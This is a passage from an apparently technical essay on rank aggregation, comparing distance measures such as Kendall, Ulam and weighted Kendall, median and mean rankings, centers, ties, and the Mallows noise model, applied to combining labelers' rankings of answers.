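This reasoning holds only if the labeler misplaced the answer by mistake. If the labeler sincerely ranks A last, the Ulam distance still counts a result of ABCDE as the smallest possible disagreement. Even a mistake that takes only one repair can be serious. If the labeler overlooks a dangerous instruction and moves the worst answer to the top, the distance is 1, the same as for swapping two harmless answers in the middle.

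### Computing the medians

The Hamming median is easy to compute even for long lists. As with the footrule, an item's contribution to the total distance depends only on its own place, so standard assignment methods find the exact answer, as Carmel, Das and Nguyen (2026) note in *A Scalable and Unified Framework to Weighted Rank Aggregation*.

Cunha and colleagues prove that finding the Cayley median is NP-hard for three rankings, the smallest number for which the problem is not trivial. By the triangle inequality, the total distance from any ranking to three reports is at least half the sum of the distances between the three pairs of reports. The total for the best of the three reports exceeds that bound by at most a third. The three-labeler cycle is the worst case, since the bound is 3 and each report has a total of 4. On random rankings, Cunha and colleagues found that the minimum was almost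 always within 1 of the bound.

Researchers published approximation methods for the Ulam distance before anyone had shown that the exact problem was hard. *Hardness of Median and Center in the Ulam Metric* (Fischer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that finding the median is NP-hard. Finding a center, a ranking whose largest distance to any report is as small as possible, was already known to be hard. The median proof needs a number of rankings that grows with the problem, so it left open whether the median might be easy to find for a few rankings. An exact method for three rankings had existed since 2021. In August 2026, Habib proved that four are enough to make the problem hard.

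Habib's proof starts from a standard hard problem. Given clauses of three statements each, where some statements are negations of others, the problem is to decide whether the statements can be made true or false so that every clause contains at least one true statement. Each appearance of a statement in a clause becomes an item, and a long block of filler items divides every ranking into an upper and a lower part. The statement items are all above the filler in two of the four rankings and all below it in the other two. In the median, each statement item has to be either above the filler, which means true, or below it, which means false.

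The first two rankings list the three items of each clause in opposite orders, so the median's total distance to them falls once for each clause that has an item above the filler. The other two list each statement and its negation in opposite orders, so the distance to them falls when all appearances of either the statement or its negation are below the filler in the median. The total distance reaches a certain minimum only if both conditions hold for every clause and statement, which is possible only if the original problem has a solution.

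In September 2026, Azgor, Chakraborty and colleagues extended the result to approximate answers in *Ulam Rank Aggregation Is Hard to Approximate for Four Rankings*. They show that treating appearances of the same statement inconsistently never helps, because any gain from the first two rankings is offset by a loss from the other two. A near-optimal ranking would therefore give a near-optimal solution to the original problem. Starting from a related problem about equations, they prove that for four rankings it is NP-hard to guarantee a total within a factor smaller than 35/34 of the minimum, or about 2.9 percent above it, and that the same holds for the center.

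With three labelers, a fast exact method is known for the Ulam median but not for the Kemeny ranking. With four or more, both are hard to find exactly, but there are methods that get as close to the minimum total Kendall distance as one likes in a reasonable time. Azgor and colleagues show that no such method exists for the Ulam distance unless every problem in the class NP can be solved quickly.

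For any distance, the report with the smallest total distance to the others is a simple approximation to the median, with a total at most twice the minimum. If R is the report closest to the median M, then by the triangle inequality its distance to any report S is at most d(R, M) + d(M, S), which is at most 2d(M, S) because S is no closer to M than R is. Summing over all reports shows that R's total is at most twice the minimum, and the best report does at least as well as R. Fischer and colleagues show that, for the Ulam distance, comparing every pair of reports is essentially the fastest way to find the best report, under standard assumptions about computation.

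Improving on the factor of 2 has been difficult. *Robust-Sorting and Applications to Ulam-Median* (2025) gives a fast method with a factor only slightly below 2, and Carmel and colleagues have the best general guarantee, 1.968. For four rankings, Azgor and colleagues achieve a factor of 5/4.

The exact problem is easier when labelers agree. Bai and colleagues show that when the minimum total Ulam distance is small, the computing time depends mainly on that total, and the number of items and labelers adds comparatively little. They obtain a similar result for centers. As with Kemeny's rule, these results don't matter for the usual labeling task, which ranks only a few responses.

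## Total, squared or worst-case distance

A distance gives one number per labeler, and a consensus rule has to combine those numbers. How to combine them is a second value judgment, separate from the choice of distance. In the five-labeler example, three labelers report ABC and two report BCA. The Kendall distance from ABC is 0 for three labelers and 2 for the other two, while the distance from BAC is 1 for all five. ABC has the smaller total distance, 4 against 5, but BAC has the smaller sum of squared distances, 5 against 8, and the smaller maximum distance, 1 against 2.

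Squaring makes two reversed pairs for one labeler count twice as much as one reversed pair for each of two labelers, while a plain total counts them equally. Comparing only the largest distances considers only the labeler farthest from the result. All three methods belong to a family of rules that raise each distance to a power and add the results. Power 1 gives the median ranking and power 2 gives the mean ranking. As the power grows, the largest distance outweighs all the others.

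### Majorities and the median

Because of the triangle inequality, a ranking that more than half of the labelers report is the only median under every distance. The same reasoning shows how large its lead must be. If k of n labelers report R, the total for any other ranking S is larger by at least

(2k − n) × d(R, S).

If k is exactly half of n, R is still a median, but other rankings may tie with it.

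This bound does not depend on the other labelers' reports, so those labelers could all switch to different rankings without changing the result. This helps if the aim is to find a correct ranking, because almost half of the labelers can be careless or malicious without doing harm. It is harsh if the aim is a fair compromise, because 51 percent of the labelers have all the influence and the other 49 percent have none.

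### Squares in the five-labeler example

Squared distances can violate the triangle inequality, so a mean ranking can differ from the majority's.

| Distance | Total for ABC | Total for BAC | Squares for ABC | Squares for BAC | Smallest sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | BAC |
| Spearman's rho | 4.9 | 7.1 | 12 | 10 | BAC |
| Footrule | 8 | 10 | 32 | 20 | BAC |
| Cayley | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5 | BAC, ACB and CBA |
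| Ulam | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | ABC |
| Hamming | 6 | 10 | 18 | 20 | ABC |

Squaring makes no difference under the Ulam distance, because ABC and BCA are only one move apart and every other ranking is at least one move from each. Under the Cayley distance, BAC, ACB and CBA are each one exchange from every report, so they tie. ACB and CBA put C above B, although all five labelers put B above C. Squaring doesn't prevent this, because the Cayley distance ignores which places are next to each other.

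The table also shows that Kemeny's rule and the Borda count disagree about these five labelers because the Borda count squares distances, not because one rule counts pairs and the other counts ranks. Kemeny's rule minimizes the sum of Kendall distances and gives ABC, while the Borda count minimizes the sum of squared rho distances and gives BAC. Minimizing the sum of unsquared rho distances also gives ABC, and minimizing the sum of squared Kendall distances also gives BAC.

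The choice of distance still matters after squaring. If three labelers report ABC and two report CBA, the rank sums are 9, 10 and 11, so the Borda count gives ABC and the two dissenters don't change the result. With squared Kendall distances, BAC and ACB tie for the lowest total at 11, while ABC totals 18. Under Kendall's distance, BAC is 1 from ABC and 2 from CBA, which adds up to the 3 between ABC and CBA. Under the rho distance, the same two distances add up to about 3.9, although ABC and CBA are only 2.8 apart, so the rho distance penalizes a compromise more.

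### Unequal distances

Contucci, Panizzi and colleagues (2014), in *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem*, propose that a consensus should spread dissatisfaction as equally as possible, as well as keeping the total low. They measure inequality by the standard deviation of the labelers' distances from the result. A standard identity connects this to squaring:

average squared distance = (average distance)² + variance,

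where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. For the five labelers, ABC has an average Kendall distance of 0.8 and a variance of 0.96, so its average squared distance is 0.64 + 0.96 = 1.6. BAC has an average distance of 1 and a variance of 0. A mean ranking therefore accepts a somewhat larger average distance in return for a more equal one.

In their simplest example, half of the voters report ABCD and half report DCBA. Every ranking then has an average Kendall distance of 3 from the voters, so all rankings tie as medians. But choosing ABCD or DCBA fully satisfies one half of the voters and fully disappoints the other, whereas six other rankings are at distance 3 from every voter.

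Equal distance from every labeler is a poor aim by itself. If all labelers report ABC, the consensus CBA is equally far from each of them, but at the maximum distance. Contucci and colleagues therefore look for equality only among rankings whose average distance is close to the minimum. They tested the idea on rankings derived from 24,921 people's ratings of five jokes. Three common voting methods produced the same order. Another order had an average distance only about 1 percent larger, and the standard deviation of its distances was more than 10 percent smaller.

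### The squared Kemeny rule

Researchers almost entirely ignored Kemeny's other proposal, the mean ranking, until Lederer and colleagues took it up as the squared Kemeny rule. Their motivating example is a hotel website where a user weights price at 60 percent, reviews at 30 percent and location at 10 percent. These weights work like shares of labelers, so price has a majority. Kemeny's rule therefore sorts the hotels by price alone, although the user presumably wanted good reviews to make up for a somewhat higher price.

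A simpler test uses six hotels in New Haven, Connecticut, ranked by price and by guests' scores. The two rankings order 10 pairs of hotels differently. With 70 percent of the weight on price, the squared Kemeny ranking matches the price ranking on 7 of those pairs and the score ranking on 3. With 60 percent, it matches the price ranking on 6.

Lederer and colleagues call this property two-rankings proportionality. Suppose that a share w of the labelers report R, the rest report S, and the two rankings differ on D pairs. A ranking that lies between them at distance x from R is at distance D − x from S, so its average squared distance is

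w × x² + (1 − w) × (D − x)².

This is smallest when x = (1 − w) × D, rounded to a whole number. Any ranking that does not lie between R and S does worse, because its distances to them add up to more than D. In the five-labeler example, w is 0.6 and D is 2, so (1 − w) × D is 0.8, which rounds to 1. BAC is the only ranking at distance 1 from both reports.

They prove that the squared Kemeny rule is the only rule that satisfies this proportionality condition together with neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Continuity means a large enough group can always overrule everyone else. The theorem is a counterpart to Young and Levenglick's theorem about Kemeny's rule, with proportionality in place of the Condorcet condition.

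Why proportionality leads to squares is easiest to see in rules that add up a penalty for each labeler. Suppose that one labeler reports T, 2d − 1 labelers report R, and T is d reversed pairs from R. The proportional result is at distance d/(2d) = ½ from R, which rounds to either 0 or 1, so R must tie with a ranking one swap closer to T. That swap adds the penalty for one reversed pair to each of the 2d − 1 labelers who reported R, so it must reduce the penalty for the labeler who reported T by 2d − 1 times that amount. If the first reversed pair adds a penalty of 1, successive pairs must therefore add 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the first d odd numbers add up to d².

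### Profiles with more than two rankings

Kemeny's rule and the squared rule can give very different results even when no ranking has a majority of the weight. Lederer and colleagues ranked 25 cities by income per person (40 percent of the weight), air quality (30 percent) and sunshine (30 percent). Kemeny's rule put San Francisco, New York, Zurich, Dublin and Sydney at the top, exactly as in the income ranking, although Zurich and Dublin are among the five least sunny cities. The squared rule replaced those two with Toronto and Dubai, and moved Paris from 9th place to 18th.

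They also ran simulations in which 30 voters formed one cluster and 10 formed another. Kemeny's rule gave rankings from inside the larger cluster, while the squared rule gave rankings between the clusters, closer to the larger one. In another simulation, they looked for the least satisfied group of each size. When that group contained less than about 80 percent of the voters, the squared rule usually left it closer to the result than Kemeny's rule did. For larger groups, Kemeny's rule did slightly better, as it must when the group is the whole electorate.

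With more than two rankings, proportionality holds only approximately. Suppose that a share α of the labelers report R, and let M be the total number of pairs. If the consensus were R, the average squared distance would be at most (1 − α)M². A consensus at distance d from R has an average of at least αd², because of the labelers at R alone. Since the squared Kemeny ranking has the smallest average,

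d ≤ M × √((1 − α)/α).

If 80 percent report R, the consensus can contradict R on at most half of all pairs. This bound gives no guarantee for shares of 50 percent or less. Lederer and colleagues calculated the true worst cases for six items and found them roughly proportional for most shares, but the consensus can still be the exact reverse of a ranking that about 17 percent report.

Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, gives an example with five items and ten labelers. One labeler reports ABCDE, and three each report AEDCB, BEDCA and CDEBA. The lone labeler is a tenth of the group, so the combined ranking should agree with them on one of the ten pairs of items. But the squared Kemeny ranking, which minimizes the sum of squared distances, is EDCBA, which disagrees with them on every pair. Its sum is 202, compared with 204 for EDCAB, which would agree with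 them that A ranks above B.

Lederer proposes a rule that guarantees every ranking its share of pairs, rounded down. Labelers start with equal parts of a budget equal to the number of pairs. The rule puts the Borda winner first and charges labelers according to how much they contributed to its score. It repeats this with the remaining items, weighting labelers by what they have left. In the five-labeler example, B comes first, and the two labelers who report BCA use 1.14 of their combined 1.2 units. The other three have more left and put A above C, so the result is BAC.

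A similar problem arises when a group must choose one scoring rule to use repeatedly. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study groups in which each voter has a set of weights for the features of an item. The usual method is to average the weights. If 60 percent of voters have one set and 40 percent have its exact opposite, the average ranks every list of items as the majority would, and the minority loses on every pair. The average minimizes the sum of squared straight-line distances to the voters' sets of weights, so squaring distances does not by itself make a rule proportional.

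Baharav and colleagues instead treat each set of weights as a direction and minimize the sum of squared angles. If the items' features vary equally in all directions, the angle between two sets is proportional to the share of pairs they order differently, and every group gets at least its share of agreement in the long run. The squared Kemeny rule behaves the same way when it ranks many items at once. On three real datasets, however, voters agreed so much that every method Baharav and colleagues tried was proportional. The methods differed in proportionality only when the researchers selected voters who disagreed more.

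### The Condorcet objection

The five-labeler example shows why Young and Levenglick rejected the mean, since A is the Condorcet winner but the mean ranking is BAC. Aubin and colleagues state that every power of the Kendall distance above 1 fails this test. Their counterexample covers powers of 2 and above, and larger versions of the five-labeler example cover powers between 1 and 2. If k + 1 labelers report ABC and k report BCA, the distances raised to the power p add up to k × 2ᵖ for ABC and 2k + 1 for BAC. For any p above 1, 2ᵖ is more than 2, so BAC has the smaller sum once k is large enough. With p = 1.1, 15 labelers are enough.

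Lederer and colleagues reply that majority rule suits elections and the search for a correct ranking, but not cases where every ranking should influence the result. Proportionality and Condorcet's principle are incompatible. For the five labelers, proportionality requires the ranking BAC, while Condorcet's principle requires A in first place.

The reply is convincing when people use the whole ranking, as on a hotel website, but weaker when a developer shows users only the top answer. ABC and BCA disagree on two pairs, A versus B and A versus C, and the proportional result gives each side one of them. But A versus B decides which answer users see, and the minority wins that pair. This kind of proportionality is based on the same judgment as Kendall's distance, that all pairs count equally.

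The mean also rewards exaggeration. Suppose two labelers report ABC and a third honestly reports BAC. The squared Kendall distances add up to 1 for ABC and 2 for BAC, so the result is ABC. If the third labeler reports BCA instead, the sums are 4 and 3, and the result is BAC, the labeler's true ranking. Under the median, the result is ABC in both cases, because two of the three labelers report it.

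### The most distant labeler

The worst-case, or minimax, consensus is a center, a ranking whose largest distance to any report is as small as possible. It protects the labeler whose ranking is farthest from the consensus, however few people share that labeler's view. In the five-labeler example with Kendall's distance, the center is BAC, which is 1 from everyone. It would still be BAC if 999 labelers reported ABC and one reported BCA, because the center depends only on which rankings appear in the profile, not on how often they appear.

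One careless report can therefore undo a near-unanimous result. Suppose that 999 labelers report ABC, and one misreads the instructions and enters the same ranking in reverse, as CBA. The largest distance to any report is then 3 for ABC but only 2 for BAC, ACB, BCA and CAB, so those four tie for first. One of them, BCA, ranks A last, although 999 of the 1,000 labelers ranked it first. The mean is far less sensitive to such an error, since six labelers who report ABC are enough to outweigh one who reports CBA.

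If the aim is to find the correct ranking, the center is a bad choice, because an isolated extreme report is more likely than the others to be a mistake. The center makes more sense as a compromise among a few parties who each have a legitimate claim to be heard, such as three regional panels that have each agreed on a ranking. With a thousand anonymous labelers, the center gives a lot of power to anyone who reports an extreme ranking, sincerely or not.

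Finding a center under Kendall's distance is also hard for long lists. Madarasi proves that the problem is NP-hard even for three rankings that are all equally far apart. In the proof's profiles, every center is also a Kemeny ranking and is equally far from all three reports. Such a ranking also has the smallest sum of squares, so the squared Kemeny rule is also NP-hard to compute. Lederer and colleagues found that standard optimization software could still handle up to 80 items when the profile contained three to five different rankings. Kemeny's ranking is a poor substitute because it can agree with the squared Kemeny ranking on as few as one pair of items, even though its sum of squares is never more than twice the minimum.

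Contucci and colleagues support egalitarian rankings with two results that seem to contradict the center's fragility. When half of the voters report ABCD and half report DCBA, the median can flip from one ranking to its reverse if a few voters stay home, while the six rankings in the middle remain equally far from both sides. In the joke data, the researchers repeatedly removed 10 or 20 percent of the voters at random, and the average distance changed less for rankings with a smaller standard deviation. This is largely arithmetic, since an average over a random sample varies in proportion to the standard deviation. Both results concern changes in how many people hold views that are already in the profile. Such changes don't affect the center, but a single report of a new and extreme view can move it.

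## Giving some errors more weight

Every distance discussed so far puts BACDE and ABCED equally far from ABCDE, although the first swaps the top two items and the second swaps the bottom two. That is a drawback when users will see only the top answer, or when a developer mainly wants to catch harmful answers at the bottom. Weighted distances let how much a swap counts depend on where it happens, which items it involves, or both.

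### Weights for places

A ranking of five items has four pairs of adjacent positions. The weighted Kendall distance gives each pair a weight, for example 8, 4, 2 and 1 from top to bottom. The distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any series of adjacent swaps that turns one into the other. With these weights, the distance from ABCDE is 8 for BACDE and 1 for ABCED.

For longer routes, the order of the swaps affects the total weight. Farnoud and Milenkovic (2014) show in *An Axiomatic Approach to Constructing Distances for Rank Comparison and Aggregation* that when the weights never increase down the list, the route with the smallest total weight moves the item that belongs in first place all the way up, then the item that belongs in second place, and so on. To get from ABCDE to EBCDA, E first passes the other four items, for a weight of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. B, C and D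 then pass A, which adds 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, for a total of 22. Sending A to the bottom first would bring the total to 29, because more of the remaining swaps would happen near the top.

The footrule has a weighted version too. The ordinary footrule is twice the total number of items that drop out of the top one, the top two and so on. Chen and colleagues give each of those shortlists its own weight. The table uses weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for both distances.

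| Reported ranking | Kendall | Weighted Kendall | Weighted footrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACDE | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| ABCED | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| BCDEA | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| EBCDA | 7 | 22 | 30 |
| EDCBA | 10 | 26 | 42 |

Under these weights, A's fall from first place to last adds less than twice as much distance as its fall from first to second. Under Kendall's distance, it adds four times as much. Choosing steep weights therefore means judging both that the top matters more and that, once an answer has lost first place, it makes little difference how far it falls.

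Weighting places does not help someone who thinks putting the worst answer first (EABCD) is a worse error than putting the best answer last (BCDEA). Both rankings are at distance 15 from ABCDE, and any symmetric distance that doesn't depend on the items' names would also place them equally far from it.

Farnoud and Milenkovic derive the weighted Kendall distance from Kemeny's axioms, using the weaker form of betweenness, which requires only one shortest route. They keep neutrality but drop normalization, and they allow a distance of 0 between different rankings. The functions that meet the remaining conditions are exactly the weighted Kendall distances. A distance of 0 is useful to someone who cares only about first place and so chooses the weights 1, 0, 0 and 0. The item with the most first places then wins, which is the plurality rule.

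Weakening Kemeny's axioms also led Can to this distance. *Distance Rationalizability of Scoring Rules* (Can, 2015) describes the two conditions: swaps at the same place have the same weight whichever items they involve, and the distance between two rankings is the sum of the weights along at least one route with the fewest swaps. With weights of 10, 3 and 1 from top to bottom, for example, moving D from the bottom of ABCD to the top gives a distance of 14. The conditions don't determine which route to use when several have the fewest swaps. A true distance has to use the one with the smallest total weight, since otherwise a detour along that route would violate the triangle inequality.

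The weights can change the consensus. Suppose that a top swap has weight p and a bottom swap has weight q, with p at least as large as q. In the seven-labeler example (three BAC, two ABC, two CAB), the total distance is 5p + 2q for ABC and 4p + 4q for BAC, and every other ranking has a larger total than BAC. ABC wins if p is less than 2q, and the two tie if p is exactly 2q. If p is larger than 2q, BAC wins, so the consensus ranks B first even though A is the Condorcet winner.

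However, an item that more than half of the labelers rank first will also come first in the aggregate ranking. Suppose a proposed ranking puts such an item lower down. The lowest-weight series of swaps from that ranking to any majority labeler's report begins by moving the item to the top. Moving it to the top of the proposed ranking therefore reduces the distance to each of those reports by the full weight of the move. By the triangle inequality, it increases the distance to each of the other reports by at most that weight. Farnoud and Milenkovic prove this result for all weights that never increase down the list, provided the top swap has some weight. The Borda count does not guarantee that such an item comes first.

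Top-heavy weights also discount strong dislike. In one of Farnoud and Milenkovic's examples, five voters report DABEC, DBACE, ADEBC, BCAED and ECABD. Kemeny's rule puts A first. If swapping two neighboring items counts two thirds as much as a swap one position higher, D comes first, although two of the five voters put it last. Farnoud and Milenkovic consider this an advantage because it keeps a few very low rankings from pulling down an otherwise popular item. It would be a serious fault if those two voters had put D last because they alone noticed that it was dangerous.

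### Comparing favorites within subsets

The setwise variant of Kemeny's rule gives errors near the top more weight without requiring anyone to choose a weight for each place. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* (Phung and Hamel, 2023) defines its distance as the number of sets of at most k items in which two rankings have different favorites. If k is 2, this is the Kendall distance. If k is 3, BACDE is at distance 4 from ABCDE, because the favorite changes in the pair AB and in the triples ABC, ABD and ABE. ABCED is only at distance 1, because the favorite changes in the pair DE but not in any triple, since every triple that contains D and E also contains an item ranked above both.

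These set-wise distances are weighted Kendall distances. Swapping two neighbors changes the favorite only in sets that contain both of them and otherwise only items below them. For five items and k = 3, there are 4, 3, 2 and 1 such sets for the four possible swaps, from top to bottom. If sets of every size count, there are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If these numbers are the weights of the swaps, the total weight of a series of swaps is the number of times it changes a set's favorite. Any series that turns one ranking into another must change the favorite at least once in each set where the rankings disagree. Moving the second ranking's items into place one at a time, starting with its top item, changes the favorite exactly once in those sets and never in the others. The smallest possible total weight, which is the weighted Kendall distance, therefore equals the set-wise distance.

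The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 have a practical meaning. If each of the five answers has a 50% chance of being withdrawn before use, independently of the others, and users get the highest-ranked answer left, then the distance between two rankings divided by 32 is the probability that they lead to different answers. For ABCDE and BACDE, this probability is 8/32, the chance that both A and B are still available.

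Phung and Hamel prefer k = 3 to Kemeny's rule because voters usually think hard about a few favorites and order the rest more or less arbitrarily, and Kemeny's rule counts the arbitrary part in full. But k = 3 gives a weaker guarantee for Condorcet winners. An item can get two thirds of the votes against every other item and still lose, though three quarters is always enough. An item that loses to every other item head-to-head can even win. With three items, k = 3 corresponds to weights of 2 and 1, which is why ABC and BAC tie in the seven-labeler example.

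### Nearly identical items

Place weights do not depend on what the items are. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's *Generalized Distances between Rankings* (2010) is motivated by web search, where two results may be nearly identical pages whose order hardly matters. It assigns each pair of items a number for how different they are, and a reversed pair adds that number to the distance instead of 1.

Suppose A and B are two wordings of the same answer and have a difference of 0.1, while every other pair has a difference of 1. BACDE is 0.1 from ABCDE, and ABCED is still 1 away, so the swap at the bottom adds ten times as much distance as the swap at the top. The distance to BCDEA falls from 4 to 3.1, and the distance to the full reversal falls from 10 to 9.1. Someone who also cares about place can multiply each swap's difference by its place weight. With the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, BACDE is 0.8 away and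 ABCED is 1, so the similarity of A and B slightly outweighs the importance of first place.

Similarity weights interfere less with majorities than place weights do. Reversing a given pair adds the same amount to the distance wherever the pair occurs in the ranking, so moving a Condorcet winner above the item directly ahead of it lowers the total distance, just as under Kemeny's rule. The weights can change the winner only if no item beats all the others.

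When they do, the result can be odd. In the nine-labeler cycle (four ABC, three BCA, two CAB), Kemeny's rule gives ABC. If the difference between A and B is 0.1, the total distance is 7.3 for ABC and 6.6 for BCA, so BCA wins. Overriding the majority for A over B now adds little to the total distance, and the consensus puts two supposedly nearly identical answers at opposite ends of the list. The three labelers who reported BCA had already placed C between A and B, which suggests that they did not consider A and B nearly identical.

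Someone therefore has to decide how similar the answers are before aggregation starts. Five answers require ten numbers, one for each pair, and the numbers depend on the standard of comparison. Two medical answers that differ only in the dose are nearly identical in wording, but one may be safe and the other dangerous. Kumar and Vassilvitskii also require the numbers to obey the triangle inequality, so if A differs from B by 0.1 and B from C by 0.1, A and C can differ by at most 0.2. Someone who judges each pair separately may easily break this condition when small differences add up.

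Near-copies still count several times against other items, even when swapping them with each other adds little to the distance. If B and C are near-copies, moving A from above both to below both still adds 2. Item weights deal with this. Kumar and Vassilvitskii multiply the weights of the two items in each reversed pair, and they prove that an item of weight 3 has the same effect as three items of weight 1 that always stay together. Conversely, giving three near-copies a weight of one third each makes them count as one item, as long as labelers keep them together.

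Item weights can also express concern about one answer. If E contains dangerous instructions and has a weight of 3 while the other answers have a weight of 1, EABCD is at distance 12 from ABCDE and BCDEA is at distance 6. Item weights therefore separate two errors that place weights cannot distinguish, but they make the distance depend on the items' names. *Item Weighted Kemeny Distance for Preference Data*, by Sciandra, Buscemi and Plaia, also starts from the observation that items may differ in importance.

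Farnoud and Milenkovic use similarity for another purpose, to get a varied list. Suppose three labelers report ABCD, CBAD and DACB, where A and C are of one kind and B and D of another. Two of the three reports alternate between the kinds, but Kemeny's rule gives ACBD, with one kind in both top places. Farnoud and Milenkovic use a weighted Cayley distance, in which exchanging two items adds 1 to the distance if they are of the same kind and 2 if they are not. The consensus is then ABCD, which alternates. Like the Cayley distance, this one does not depend on how far apart the exchanged items are in the list. Farnoud and Milenkovic suggest that an ideal distance would depend on both position and identity, but expect it to be hard to compute.

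### Ties and unranked items

Labelers may find two answers equally good, or rank only the few they care about. Kumar and Vassilvitskii break ties arbitrarily, which *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) calls unacceptable when many items have the same score. If a labeler ties answers A through E and a program breaks the ties alphabetically, the program treats that labeler as preferring A to B, B to C, and so on.

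For Kendall's distance, the usual solution is to add a penalty p for each pair that one ranking orders and the other ties. The rankings AB and BA are 1 apart, and a tie between A and B is p from each, so the triangle inequality requires p to be at least 1/2. Duchin and Tapp use 1/2, as Kemeny did. They show that the distance then equals the average number of reversed pairs when the same random order is used to break all the ties in both rankings. A higher penalty treats a tie as partly opposed to either order.

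Duchin and Tapp treat the items a voter leaves out as tied below the listed ones. Under Kendall's distance, a labeler's ranking that lists only A is at distance 3 from the ranking ABCDE, because B, C, D and E form six tied pairs and each adds 1/2.

The footrule also needs a rule for assigning ranks to omitted items, because it uses ranks and an omitted item has none. Fagin and colleagues, who extended both distances to rankings with ties, give each omitted item the average of the remaining places. Duchin and Tapp call this the averaged convention and prefer a pessimistic one, which gives every omitted item the last place. They compare the ballots ABDF and BCA. With six candidates, A to F, the first ballot omits C and E, and the second omits D, E and F.

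| Item | Pessimistic ranks | Difference | Averaged ranks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 and 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 |
| C | 6 and 2 | 4 | 5.5 and 2 | 3.5 |
| D | 3 and 6 | 3 | 3 and 5 | 2 |
| E | 6 and 6 | 0 | 5.5 and 5 | 0.5 |
| F | 4 and 6 | 2 | 4 and 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 12 | | 10 |

Duchin and Tapp's distance is half the footrule, so the ballots are 6 apart under the pessimistic convention and 5 apart under the averaged one. The two conventions can differ much more on short ballots. With ten items, a ballot that names only A and one that names only B are 9 apart under the pessimistic convention and 5 apart under the averaged one.

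The pessimistic convention assumes that leaving an item out is as bad as ranking it last. That fits a labeler who lists every acceptable answer and rejects the rest. The averaged convention assumes that the labeler has no opinion about the order of the omitted items but thinks they are worse than the listed ones. As an odd side effect, E adds 0.5 to the distance even though neither voter ranked it, because one voter left out more items than the other (see the row for E).

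Duchin and Tapp choose the pessimistic convention because it lets them build every distance from small steps, such as exchanging two listed candidates or adding one name at the end of a ballot. Under the averaged convention, adding a name also changes the ranks of all the candidates still missing. The pessimistic convention makes the geometry simpler, but that isn't evidence about what voters mean when they leave candidates unranked.

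Chen and colleagues prove that the order of the omitted items does not affect the footrule if the two lists have the same length and every item appears on at least one of them. For example, ABC and ADE are 8 apart in whatever order D and E are added to the first list and B and C to the second. The same holds for their weighted footrule.

Neither convention suits a labeler who never saw an answer. That labeler hasn't ranked it below the others, so the natural choice is to leave out every pair that contains it. But giving those pairs a penalty of 0 breaks the triangle inequality, because a labeler who saw only C would be at distance 0 from both ABC and BAC, even though those two rankings differ. A developer can still add up these penalties to choose a ranking, but they no longer form a distance. It therefore helps to record whether a labeler rejected an answer, ran out of time or never had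 the chance to judge it.

### Who chooses the weights

One objection to this freedom is that an analyst can choose the result by choosing the weights. In the seven-labeler example, A wins if the ratio between the top and bottom weights is below 2, and B wins if it is above 2. An analyst who has seen the reports can easily work this out, choose the ratio that produces the preferred winner, and defend it as a reasonable view of how much the top matters. Farnoud and Milenkovic give an example with seven voters in which the winner changes when each weight is one third of the one above it instead of two thirds. *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* mentions the more general result that essentially every voting rule fits some distance, though the distance may be unnatural.

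Equal weights are also a value judgment, but nobody can adjust them after seeing the rankings. A developer who uses unequal weights can get the same protection by publishing them before collecting any rankings. Weighting only places also helps, because the analyst then can't favor an item by name. If those weights never increase down the list, an item that most labelers rank first always wins. Similarity and item weights need more scrutiny, because whoever sets them knows which answers they affect.

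Fixing the weights in advance prevents manipulation but doesn't make them right. They are better justified when they are derived from the intended use. Farnoud and Milenkovic suggest click rates for search results and, for voting, experiments on how people value different ranks. Kumar and Vassilvitskii report that users clicked the first search result 48.8 percent of the time, the second 14.6 percent and the third 8.9 percent. Swapping the first two results therefore shifts about six times as many clicks as swapping the second and third.

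Yet more than one set of weights can suit the same use. Besides click rates, Kumar and Vassilvitskii try the discounts from a standard score for search quality and a cutoff. The discounts weight the first swap about 2.8 times as heavily as the second, while the cutoff weights the first five swaps equally. In the seven-labeler example, B wins if the Kendall distance is weighted by the click rates or the discounts, and A wins if it is weighted by the cutoff.

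Giving the top swap all the weight is not obviously right, even when users will see only the top answer. It makes B win with three first places, but it treats the two labelers who report CAB as equally disappointed by A and B, although they prefer A. One could instead measure each labeler's loss by the rank they gave to the answer that users see. The totals are then the rank sums, 12 for A and 13 for B, so A wins. This loss is not a distance, because it is not symmetric. Showing A to someone who reports BCA gives a loss of 3, while showing B to someone who reports ABC gives a loss of 2. A symmetric distance has to use the same weights for how much first place in the result matters, which depends on how the developer will use the result, and for how much labelers mind a given answer, which depends on the labelers.

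To check how sensitive the consensus is to the choice of weights, an analyst can recompute it over the whole range that someone could reasonably defend and report where it changes. In the five-labeler example (three ABC, two BCA), it never changes, because a majority reports the same ranking. For the seven labelers, it changes at a ratio of 2, well inside the range that Kumar and Vassilvitskii's three weightings cover, so a developer who announces A or B as the winner should also publish that threshold.

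## Distance as a theory of how labelers make mistakes

How people will use a result can guide the choice of distance. When labelers are all trying to report the same correct ranking, their mistakes can guide it too, because a ranking farther from the correct one should be a less likely mistake.

### The Mallows model

The best-known model of such mistakes is the Mallows model, which C. L. Mallows published in 1957. If T is the correct ranking, a labeler reports the ranking R with probability

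φ^d(R, T) / Z,

where φ is a number between 0 and 1, and Z is the sum of φ^d(S, T) over all rankings S, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of distance from the truth multiplies the probability by φ. If φ is close to 0, labelers are almost always right, and if φ is close to 1, their reports are almost random.

With Kendall's distance, the model describes a process that goes back to Condorcet, as Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah explain in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (2015). A labeler compares each pair of items separately, gets each comparison right with probability p > 1/2, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. Each wrong comparison multiplies a ranking's probability by φ = (1 − p)/p. If p is 2/3, φ is 1/2. When the correct ranking is ABC, labelers report ABC with probability 8/21, BAC and ACB with probability 4/21 each, BCA and CAB with 2/21 each,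 and CBA with 1/21.

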